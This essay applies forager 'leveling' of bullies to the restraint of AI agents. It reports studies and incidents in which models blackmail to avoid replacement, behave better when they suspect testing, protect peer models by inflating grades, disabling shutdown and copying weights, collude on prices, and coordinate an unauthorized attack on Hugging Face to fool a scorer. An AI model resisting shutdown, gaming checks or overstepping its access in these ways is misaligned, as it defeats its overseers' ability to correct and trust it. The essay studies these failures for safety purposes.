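His conclusion is convincing for the case he examined, but he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, which he thinks would probably be better when the targets are known. His target also needed no maintainers, whereas today's agents still need people to repair their hardware. If people refused, copies in known data centers would gradually fail, though hidden copies might last much longer.

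### Which copy to blame

Governments might not know at first that an AI agent was responsible for an attack, whereas foragers who agreed to kill a tyrant knew which man had offended. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. The participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. According to RAND, they learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents.

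In practice, investigators have had trouble identifying whose AI agents were responsible for an incident. In September 2026, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. KTVU reports that the research lab Transluce found the tactics resembled those OpenAI's agents had used in earlier incidents, but could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

After identifying the copy that committed an offense, people also have to find out why it did so. The cause may be in the weights all the copies share, or it may be specific to that copy, such as its instructions, its saved files or a setup error. If the fault is in the weights, deleting that copy leaves the same fault in all the others. If a user ordered the offense, deleting every copy would punish people who had nothing to do with it and leave that user free to try another model.

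Investigators have one advantage over a forager band. They can start 100 fresh copies, put each in the same situation, and count how many misbehave, then change the instructions and count again. A band could not rerun a man's life to learn whether his temper or his circumstances had made him kill. However, the test is only as good as its imitation of the original situation, and a capable model might recognize the test and behave better.

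Ridiculing or punishing one copy doesn't by itself change the others, because their weights stay the same. A developer can change all the copies it controls by retraining the model, giving every copy new instructions, or removing some of their tools. It can't do any of this to copies running on stolen hardware, or to copies that other people run from public weights on their own machines.

Copying also makes it harder to say who the offender is. Suppose a copy steals money, starts two new copies with complete records of what it did, and then shuts itself down. The two new copies have an equal claim to be the thief. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in which surgeons divide a person's brain between two bodies. He argued that it matters less which of the two is the original person than how much of that person's mind continues in each.

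For leveling, it is also more useful to ask what continues in each copy than which copy is the thief. If both new copies have the stolen money and the same plan, people need to stop both. A third copy that runs from the same weights but has no access to the money may need only closer monitoring.

This may be hard to explain to the people who depend on that third copy. A clinic that has used a model for years without trouble would have to give it up because of something another copy did, perhaps in another country. Its staff could fairly object that their copy had harmed nobody. The wider the shutdown, the more people would have a similar reason to oppose it.

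## Whether the threat of punishment would restrain an AI agent

If an AI agent behaved well because it knew people could shut it down, they would seldom have to do so. Foragers relied heavily on this kind of deterrence. A Hadza man who thought of bullying his neighbors knew that they all had poisoned arrows. Wrangham, following Boehm, argues that a group able to kill its strongest member safely could kill anybody, so even a reputation for selfishness or causing trouble became dangerous.

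Punishment can restrain people through deterrence, selection or conscience. Deterrence means someone holds back because he expects to be punished. Selection works over generations, if offenders leave fewer descendants. Conscience means someone has accepted the rule as his own and keeps it even when nobody would find out. All three lead to the same behavior while people are watching. But people could not watch a far more capable AI agent all the time, so it matters which of the three would restrain it.

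### Whether executions made humans tamer

Wrangham's theory that executions made humans tamer is the boldest claim about selection. It is a version of the self-domestication hypothesis, the idea that humans domesticated one another and changed much as dogs did.

Much of the argument goes back to an experiment that the biologist Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues began in Novosibirsk in 1959. They put a gloved hand into each young fox's cage, recorded how the fox reacted, and bred from roughly the tamest tenth. Several generations later, the foxes sought human contact. Many also had floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts or unusual coats, although the researchers had selected only for tameness. Biologists call this group of traits the domestication syndrome.

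Human fossils show some of the same changes. Wrangham points to shorter faces, smaller teeth, lighter bodies, smaller differences between the sexes and, in the last 30,000 years, smaller brains. One-on-one fights are 100 to 1,000 times rarer among living people than among chimpanzees or bonobos.

The genetic evidence concerns neural crest cells, which migrate through the early embryo and help form the face, pigment cells and adrenal glands. If selection for tameness reduced the number or movement of these cells, it could change faces and coats as a side effect. Laboratory tests suggest that lower activity of the gene BAZ1B makes neural crest cells form and migrate more slowly in our species than they did in Neanderthals.

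Critics dispute nearly every step. The foxes came from farms where their ancestors had lived in captivity for about 50 years, and some of the supposedly new traits were already present. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, add that foxes bred to be more fearful and aggressive also developed white spots. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, argue that domestic animals have only a few traits in common, and that these need not have the same genetic cause. In chickens, for example, several traits at first seemed to depend on the same piece of DNA, but more generations of crossbreeding showed that the traits depended on separate pieces close together.

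Other explanations don't require executions. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, accept that the syndrome exists but attribute it mainly to changes in how captive animals breed. For instance, males may no longer have to fight for mates. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, proposes something similar for humans. Among recent hunter-gatherers, he finds that population density is by far the strongest influence on mating systems, which affect how hard men compete for wives. He also doubts that language or weapons can explain the timing, since human faces kept getting more lightly built long after both had appeared.

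Direct evidence of violence is inconclusive. One comparison found injuries in about 5% of skulls from both early *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, but it is hard to tell whether a fight or a hunting accident caused an injury. The evidence that human anatomy changed is therefore much better than the evidence that executions caused the change.

### Learning not to get caught

Even if the hypothesis is right, executions may have left much of human aggression intact. Wrangham notes that impulsive and planned aggression depend on different brain mechanisms, so impulsive aggression could decline while planned aggression stayed high. Executions would have removed men who attacked people in a rage, because they were easy to identify, but the men who planned the executions presumably survived to raise their children.

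Boehm wrote that predatory people usually don't dare to behave as they would like, but "their predatory inclinations are retained and passed on to offspring." They avoid punishment by behaving well when misbehaving would be dangerous. Hendrycks (2023) applies this point to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where he expects the same difficulty with an AI system that can tell when people are testing it. He compares such a system to the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road.

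Shilton and colleagues think that human evolution favored emotional control rather than tameness. People can suppress their anger, moderate it or work it up, depending on the situation and the local rules. If they are right, our ancestors became better at choosing when to be aggressive, which made them easier to live with but not necessarily harmless.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how repeated testing could produce careful AI models instead of tame ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models. Of these, 600 are tame, 300 are reckless and misbehave whenever it would benefit them, and 100 are careful and misbehave only when they are confident that nobody is watching. Each round of tests catches 90% of the reckless models and 1% of the careful ones, and the developer discards those models.

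| Rounds completed | Tame | Reckless | Careful | Share the next round would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 27% |
| 1 | 600 | 30 | 99 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 600 | 3 | 98 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 600 | fewer than 1 | 97 | 0.2% |

Three rounds of testing removed 300 dangerous models, but the share that would misbehave unobserved fell only from 40% to 14%. Almost all of the dangerous models that remain are careful ones, which the tests rarely catch. The test results therefore overstate the improvement, making the remaining models look about 150 times better than the original ones.

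### When a threat provokes the offense

Deterrence works only on an agent that can foresee punishment, would rather avoid it, and thinks that people would probably catch it if it misbehaved and would otherwise leave it alone. A single copy that will stop running at the end of its task has little to lose from being stopped an hour early. It might still hold back if it had a goal that other copies could pursue only while people trusted them.

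The threat of shutdown couldn't deter an agent that didn't mind being shut down, but such an agent would also have no reason of its own to resist. To make the threat effective, a developer would have to give the agent something it wanted to keep, and the agent might then resist shutdown to keep it.

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action. In the best-known experiment, a model could read and send email at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or use the affair against him.

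Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a control experiment, where no model faced replacement or had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, none used blackmail. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

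These rates don't predict how often agents would blackmail people in real companies. Anthropic had invented the company, placed the threat and the secret close together in the model's messages, and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Some models may have continued the story as its details seemed to suggest. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time, according to passages of its report reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The control experiment is still good evidence that circumstances can lead an otherwise harmless model to blackmail someone.

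The planned replacement was not a punishment, because the model had done nothing wrong and could not save itself by behaving well. This weakens deterrence. If an agent wants only to keep running, blackmail improves its chances whenever people replace agents that try blackmail less often than well-behaved ones. If people replaced 5% of well-behaved agents and 90% of blackmailers, the agent would do much better to behave. But if it knows that its replacement is otherwise certain, even a 1% chance that blackmail will work is an improvement.

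Foragers mostly avoided this problem. They usually began with ridicule and criticism, which a man could end by changing his behavior. If they later decided to kill him, they kept the decision secret, so he had no time to do anything desperate. AI developers, by contrast, replace nearly every model within a few years, however well it has behaved, and often announce the date in advance.

Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models reduces what a model would lose by being retired, which might make the model less likely to resist. But the promise covers well-behaved and badly behaved models alike, so it gives models no reason to behave better.

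A human coalition could also provoke an agent merely by discussing whether to shut it down. Anthropic's report, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, raises the possibility that a model would act against a person or group that did not yet pose an immediate threat. An agent that could read the coalition's messages would have much more time to respond than the model in the experiment, which had only an afternoon. The coalition would therefore be safer if it told the agent early what conduct would lead to a shutdown and kept any plan to carry one out private.

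Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in its test. That is a large improvement on the earlier rate of 96%, but the test had been public for months by then, and a model might recognize it.

### Retraining instead of removing

Retraining a model can correct every copy its developer controls, whereas an execution removes one person without changing anyone else's inclinations. Retraining can also work much faster than selection, which Wrangham estimates has acted on humans for at least 12,000 generations. A developer can correct a model many times in a few weeks.

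Withdrawing a model is closer to execution, but a developer can still build the next model from the same base or train it on much of the same data. If the fault came from either, the new model may have it too.

Competition may select for the faults that developers are trying to remove. Hendrycks compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second has more options and will sometimes make more money, so businesses may prefer it and rivals may copy it. Foragers had a simpler task because the people a bully hurt also decided what happened to him, whereas the buyers of an AI agent may never meet the people it harms.

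AI systems may make it much easier to correct AI misconduct. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems carrying out research themselves had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If this works more widely, developers could correct far more kinds of misconduct than they have staff to study. But someone has to notice a failure before it can be targeted, and a careful agent would try to hide its failures. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

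### From obeying a rule to accepting it

Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, doubt that executions deserve as much emphasis as Wrangham gives them. They point out that people are also less likely to learn from someone the group disapproves of, and they describe how a rule can become part of a person's conscience. Foragers may at first oppose a bully because he makes their lives worse. Over time they come to see bullying as wrong in itself, and their children learn this before they ever meet a bully.

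The closest equivalent in an AI model would be training that affects how it behaves in situations it has never encountered. Anthropic looked for this when it tried to eliminate blackmail by its models. It found that training a model on situations very similar to the test reduced blackmail on the test but did little to improve its behavior elsewhere. Training that included the reasons for behaving well carried over better to other situations. This is encouraging, though a model that gives good reasons for a rule has not necessarily accepted it.

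Hendrycks describes a more mechanical kind of conscience, a separate program that would check each action an agent is considering and block the unacceptable ones, even when no human was watching. But the program is more like a guard than a conscience, because the agent might still prefer the blocked action and look for a way around the program. Hendrycks recognizes that the program would have to be robust enough that the agent couldn't destroy it.

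Researchers have trouble telling whether training has given a model a conscience or taught it to recognize tests. In a version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the model's reasoning may also have differed in other ways between the two sets of runs.

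Better evidence came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training reduced such behavior from 13% to 0.4% of test runs in OpenAI's o3 model. But the trained models' outputs also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself made the models behave better. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the models being careful because they might be in a test, though exactly how much is unknown.

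### How to tell tame from careful

A tame agent would behave equally well however likely it thought it was to be caught, while a careful agent would behave worse the less likely it thought this was. Researchers could in principle tell them apart by varying how closely an agent thinks people are watching it and measuring its behavior each time. But they would have to convince the agent that nobody was watching when they were, which becomes harder as the agent's abilities increasingly exceed theirs.

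Monitoring real work avoids some of this difficulty. If developers regularly examined a random sample of an agent's ordinary tasks, even a careful agent would have to behave well most of the time, because it could not easily limit its good behavior to tests. But the monitoring would have to find offenses that the agent had tried to hide. If developers corrected only the clumsily hidden ones, the result would be the same as in the calculation with the 1,000 models.

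Developers would also need to examine what goes on inside a model, since behavior alone may not reveal an inclination that the model never acts on. They can inspect the weights and record the model's internal activity, an advantage no forager had, but they can't yet interpret most of what they find. If they learned to, they could correct an inclination before it led to any offense, provided the correction removed it and didn't merely make it harder to detect.

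An agent might also behave well only while it is weak. Hendrycks suggests that a slightly selfish agent could become more selfish as it gained power and found that selfishness helped it reach its other goals. No test of a weak agent could rule this out. A developer could increase an agent's power in small steps and check its behavior after each one, but this would work only while people could still take that power back.

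Repeated correction is therefore most likely to produce a tame agent if it begins while the agent is still weak, reaches hidden offenses as well as obvious ones, and improves behavior in situations the training never covered. Buyers must also not reward developers for skipping the correction. People would then rarely need to threaten the agent. If any of these conditions fails, the agent might behave perfectly for years because it has correctly judged that people can still stop it.

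## Whether AI agents side with one another

An AI agent would be harder to stop if other agents took its side. A forager who tried to dominate his camp often faced the others alone, so they had the advantage of numbers. But a company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, and people trying to level one of them might have to contend with many others.

AI agents can work together or act alike without forming a coalition. A developer may assign 50 copies of an agent to one job, such as checking different parts of a large program. The copies cooperate because the developer told them to, and the developer can normally end the job. Agents can also behave alike without any agreement, much as drivers who have never met all leave early to avoid traffic. People have most to fear from agents that cooperate against the wishes of those in charge, and neither assigned teamwork nor similar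 behavior is good evidence that agents would do that.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Agents can harm people by behaving alike, even without an agreement between them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They told each agent to pursue long-run profit and showed it past prices, but never suggested collusion and gave the agents no way to communicate. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, at their customers' expense. A small change in the instructions lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. The agents' written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war.

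Two sellers can keep prices high without any agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two sellers who both charge a high price split a profit of 100 in each round. A seller who undercuts the other takes the whole 100 once, but then a price war leaves both with nothing. If the market has a probability p of continuing for another round, keeping the price high brings each seller an expected total of 50/(1 − p). That is more than 100 whenever p is above one half, so each seller would keep its price high even if it wished the other harm.

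Agents sometimes collude openly as well. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, described a competition in which AI models operated vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to the other models, and they accepted. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and kept the good ones to itself. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to make money, and it apparently applied that instruction to its partners as well as its customers.

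### Preferring AI-written text

An agent might also favor other AI systems without meaning to. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a human and the other by an AI. When GPT-4 wrote the AI descriptions, the models chose the items it described about 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. A small group of human raters chose those items about 36%, 61% and 58% of the time, respectively.

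For papers and films, the human raters also leaned toward the AI's text, so part of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The difference for products is harder to explain by writing quality. But the models might have favored a human who wrote in the same style just as strongly, which would indicate a preference for the style rather than loyalty to other AIs.

The preference could still weaken a human coalition. If a woman said an agent had cheated her, people might ask an AI assistant to judge between her account and the agent's. If the assistant found the agent's account more convincing because of how it was written, it would help the agent without having decided to. Laurito and colleagues did not test disputes like this.

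### Protecting another model from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would protect another AI. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, office tasks in which another AI, called the peer, was at risk. In one task, the model graded the peer's work, and the company would shut the peer down if its score was too low. In another, the model had instructions to move only recent files off a server that was about to close. The file containing the peer's weights was older, so a model that obeyed would leave the peer behind.

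All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or pretended to comply when they expected people to be monitoring them. The rate reached 99% in the most extreme case. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting the peer.

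The models learned about their past cooperation with the peer from company records or a stored memory. The cooperation score was 9.5 out of 10 for a helpful peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. The models protected helpful peers more, but they sometimes also protected peers they recognized as uncooperative.

A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the eight models. It mostly confirmed that models protect peers and that they protect helpful ones more, but it didn't reliably reproduce the rates. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, they also got results that differed from their published ones. Google may have changed the model since. Either way, the 99% figure is weak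 evidence of what models do in general.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. The four models tested this way did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. This is the best reason to doubt that the models were favoring other AIs. They may have been trying to avoid getting anyone fired or deleted, which would still be a problem for people who needed an honest report on a dangerous agent.

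More capable models might protect their peers less. Among the five Qwen3.5 models in the replication, the smaller ones generally protected peers more. But more time to reason had no consistent effect. It increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Training didn't remove the behavior in the one small model that the replication followed through three stages. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct fell only from 16.3% to 15.1%. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but pretending to comply under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who checked only for copied weights would have thought the training had worked, even though the model had partly shifted from reckless misconduct to a more careful kind.

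These experiments have further weaknesses. Another AI model judged many of the results, and a reader of the replication complained that its findings were hard to interpret without the transcripts. A model that protects a peer might make a good recruit for a coalition, but the peer did nothing in return, so the experiments don't show that agents would act together as a coalition requires.

### The attack on Hugging Face

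In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted together on a large scale and without permission. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. This account comes mainly from their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and from OpenAI's own report, published the same day.

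To test how well its models could exploit security flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from one another. It mistakenly gave many of them tasks that couldn't be done in the intended way. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, many of them about ways to cheat on the test.

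On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning, it extracted private data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server and became one of the attack's main coordinators. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part in the attack, and about 700 agents took part in total.

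The attack slowed around 01:30 on July 12, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI didn't realize until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Over the following days it shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack.

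### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to pass their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. The two motives overlapped. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

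The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected OpenAI's scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

The agents could cooperate easily because they all wanted the same thing and could all have it. A trick that fooled the scorer would have helped every agent without taking anything from any of them, as in Ihara's model, where each ally gets the full prize. Agents competing for a limited supply of chips or money would have had much more to disagree about.

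Even so, several agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. One agent promised to do this and then tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent had already lost its chance of passing and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have gone ahead with the experiment.

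Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, which makes human coalitions fragile. But many of the agents that volunteered had little time left to work or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they were giving up less than it seems. A forager who volunteered to confront a tyrant risked more, because he could have been killed and would otherwise have lived.

The board also acquired a leader, an agent with an unusually large budget that sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. It could not force anyone to obey, so its position was closer to a respected hunter's than to a chief's.

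### Which agents objected

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their instructions, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

The investigators found a few exceptions. One agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen login details but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When a third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, a fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security. The third agent accepted the veto.

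No agent told a human what was happening. The investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and some of those decided that reporting wasn't their task or that they had nobody to report to. The agent that refused to take part also seems not to have reported it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted to know that agent's name so that people could honor it.

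The human plotters Wrangham describes risked the first person they approached warning the target. The agent that started the board took a similar risk with every agent that might read it, but none of the 1,200 reported it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes agents will inform on one another. However, OpenAI hadn't given them an obvious way to report, and they might have behaved differently if it had.

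The agents broke people's rules, but there is little evidence that they saw people as opponents. They tried hard to deceive the automatic scorer and get past automatic security checks. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to hide from humans.

### How training contributed

The agents' cooperation came partly from their training. OpenAI had trained the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, to be persistent and to work with other agents. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another notes through a channel that OpenAI hadn't meant them to use for that. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced this unofficial communication. As training went on, the more serious forms, such as sharing data without permission, became much more common.

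People also missed a chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on June 27 led staff to an earlier message board, but they decided not to stop the test. After a more serious alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline and replaced it with a fresh one, which erased the messages. The agents were communicating again by July 8, because the habit was stored in the model's weights and erasing the messages couldn't remove it.

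Each copy of these agents started with a tendency to look for other agents, whereas new members of a human conspiracy have to learn of the plan from existing members. Useful material could also outlast the agents that produced it. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the same system.

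The models' behavior also depended on the conditions they ran in. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. One of the investigators called it a major warning shot in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both views can be right, because the conditions that caused the attack were unusual but may become common as agents take on longer jobs and work alongside more agents.

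OpenAI also had some control over the outside investigation. It chose the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove nonpublic information. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The agreed questions didn't include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The attack is therefore strong evidence that agents can quickly form a large, unauthorized coalition, but not that they would do so to gain power over people or to protect an agent that was trying to gain it.

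### Why copies might stick together

The Hugging Face attack may have gone as smoothly as it did partly because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. Such copies tend to reason alike, so each can guess what another will do by considering what it would do itself.

Suppose two copies of an AI agent have broken a rule together and each can report the other. With invented numbers, each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each copy therefore gets more by reporting, whether the other stays silent (5 instead of 3) or reports (1 instead of 0). Two strangers who reasoned this way would both report, and both would do worse than if they had stayed silent.

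A copy might instead consider the probability p that the other copy will make the same choice. It can then expect 3p from silence and p + 5(1 − p) from reporting, so silence is better when p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one copy's silence doesn't cause the other's. But copies that found it convincing could keep each other's secrets without exchanging a message.

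Copies can also pass on their work easily. About ten hours after one agent started the board, another arrived with the same task and more time left to work. The first agent gave the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. These two agents had no rank to fight over, whereas Alofu became alpha only after Pimu was dead.

### Why copies might fall out

Copies of an AI model can have different aims even though their weights are identical. One copy may be working for a bank while another helps someone trying to rob it. If both follow their conflicting instructions, thinking alike mostly helps each anticipate the other.

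Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze more than a thousand long transcripts, some of them from agents running on the same model. The copies doing the analysis helped expose what the other copies had done, though they often accepted the attackers' point of view too readily. The investigators didn't catch them lying but couldn't rule it out.

Copies can fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them all. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues had five agents running on the same model share a resource, such as fish in a lake, that would collapse if they took too much. All but the most capable models failed to sustain it, and even the best did so less than 54% of the time. The agents could talk to one another, and they did worse when the researchers prevented this. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found large differences between models in a game about giving.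 Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became generous over several generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. These models are now old, and the July attack suggests that newer ones cooperate much better, at least when their interests coincide.

Coordination also broke down at times during the attack. The agents developed rules for asking others to wait and for vetoing a plan, but some agents ignored these rules. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work after it had told everyone to wait.

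The agents also couldn't reliably tell who was speaking, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. But a signature can't prove what the sender is or whose instructions it follows, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

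A human investigator could exploit this by posing as an agent and asking about the plan. To keep investigators out, agents would need a way to prove what they were and what they intended, perhaps by letting one another inspect their weights or records. That might be difficult for agents with different owners, who usually keep such things private. Developers could also copy a test that let agents verify one another's intentions, and use it to help people verify them too.

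## Whether other AI agents could help humans do the leveling

People too weak to restrain a very capable AI agent might recruit other AI agents to help. An AI ally could work as fast as the target, look for the target's copies day and night, and perhaps recognize a plan that no human would notice. But people would have to find AIs willing to take their side, and they would then have to live with allies that were also much more capable than humans.

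### A Leviathan made of AIs

Hendrycks worries that AIs could do harm together even if developers gave each one a good goal. An AI's work might clash with that of other AIs, or it might delegate tasks to AIs with their own aims. Governments have the same trouble, and he notes that in 2010 one part of the US government urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. He concludes that making each AI safe isn't enough, and that something must also restrain AIs as a group.

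He proposes a reverse dominance hierarchy of AIs, assisted by people. The members could have different goals, but they would band together against any AI that tried to seize power, whether for itself or for a malicious person. He calls this alliance an AI Leviathan, after Hobbes, because its members would give up some of their power in return for protection and order. He wants developers to build the technical means for open cooperation between AIs early on. He points out that the internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches haven't made up for it.

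The name combines two quite different arrangements. Boehm's foragers acted together against an upstart, then went back to living without a ruler, whereas Hobbes's Leviathan is a permanent ruler whose subjects have given up the right to remove it. An alliance strong enough to restrain any AI would probably also be strong enough to rule people, so it would matter a great deal which arrangement it resembled.

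Hendrycks acknowledges that the alliance would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that power often ends up in very few hands, as with the eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of humanity. He adds that a weak forager with a weapon could kill a strong one, but people might not find a comparable weapon against an AI with few vulnerabilities. The allied AIs might also collude against people, which he says would be catastrophic. He still finds it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

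An alliance that removed one powerful AI might create a new problem by freeing another from its main rival. Elsewhere in his paper, Hendrycks describes a similar effect in gut bacteria, which help people digest food but can multiply out of control after antibiotics kill their competitors.

### Rewarding AIs for exposing one another

The science fiction writer David Brin would rely on rivalry among AIs instead of a standing alliance. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 essay for Wired, he argued that free societies restrain powerful people mostly by setting them against one another. Someone facing a clever lawyer, for example, hires another clever lawyer. Brin wants to reward AIs that expose the misconduct of other AIs. He would also give each AI a verifiable identity tied to specific hardware, so that others could tell which AI they were dealing with and hold it responsible.

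This requires less trust than an alliance, because an informer doesn't have to care about people as long as it expects them to reward it. It could also make conspiracies much riskier. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that none would report it would be about 6 in a million (0.99¹²⁰⁰). Yet none of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident reported it. A reward might have changed that, but copies of one model may all stay silent for the same reasons. Informers would therefore be more useful if they ran on different models from the agents they were watching.

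If one AI accused another, people would have to judge the accusation, and both AIs might be very persuasive. This is easiest when the accuser can point to something people can check, such as a stolen password or a hidden copy of the accused AI on a particular machine. People might never have found this evidence alone, but they could recognize it once they knew where to look. An accusation about what another AI intends to do next year would be much harder to check.

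Rewards for reporting can also encourage the wrong behavior. An AI might tempt others into misconduct so that it could report them, or two AIs might take turns exposing each other's trivial offenses while keeping quiet about serious ones. If people rewarded reports with computing power, the most successful informer would grow stronger with each one and could become the next upstart.

### Which side the other AIs would take

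Neither proposal would work if AIs consistently preferred to side with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to focus on the dangers of advanced AI, predicted in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He thought humans couldn't take part in their agreements, partly because we can't reason reliably about such an AI's code.

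The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AIs would naturally form a coalition against people. People build AIs and put each one to work for somebody in particular, so AIs would start out as part of human society, competing with one another.

Some of Hanson's critics reply that stronger groups have often united against weaker ones despite their own quarrels. Humans who fought one another still wiped out or tamed other species. European states divided most of Africa while remaining rivals, and their rivalries usually did not protect African rulers.

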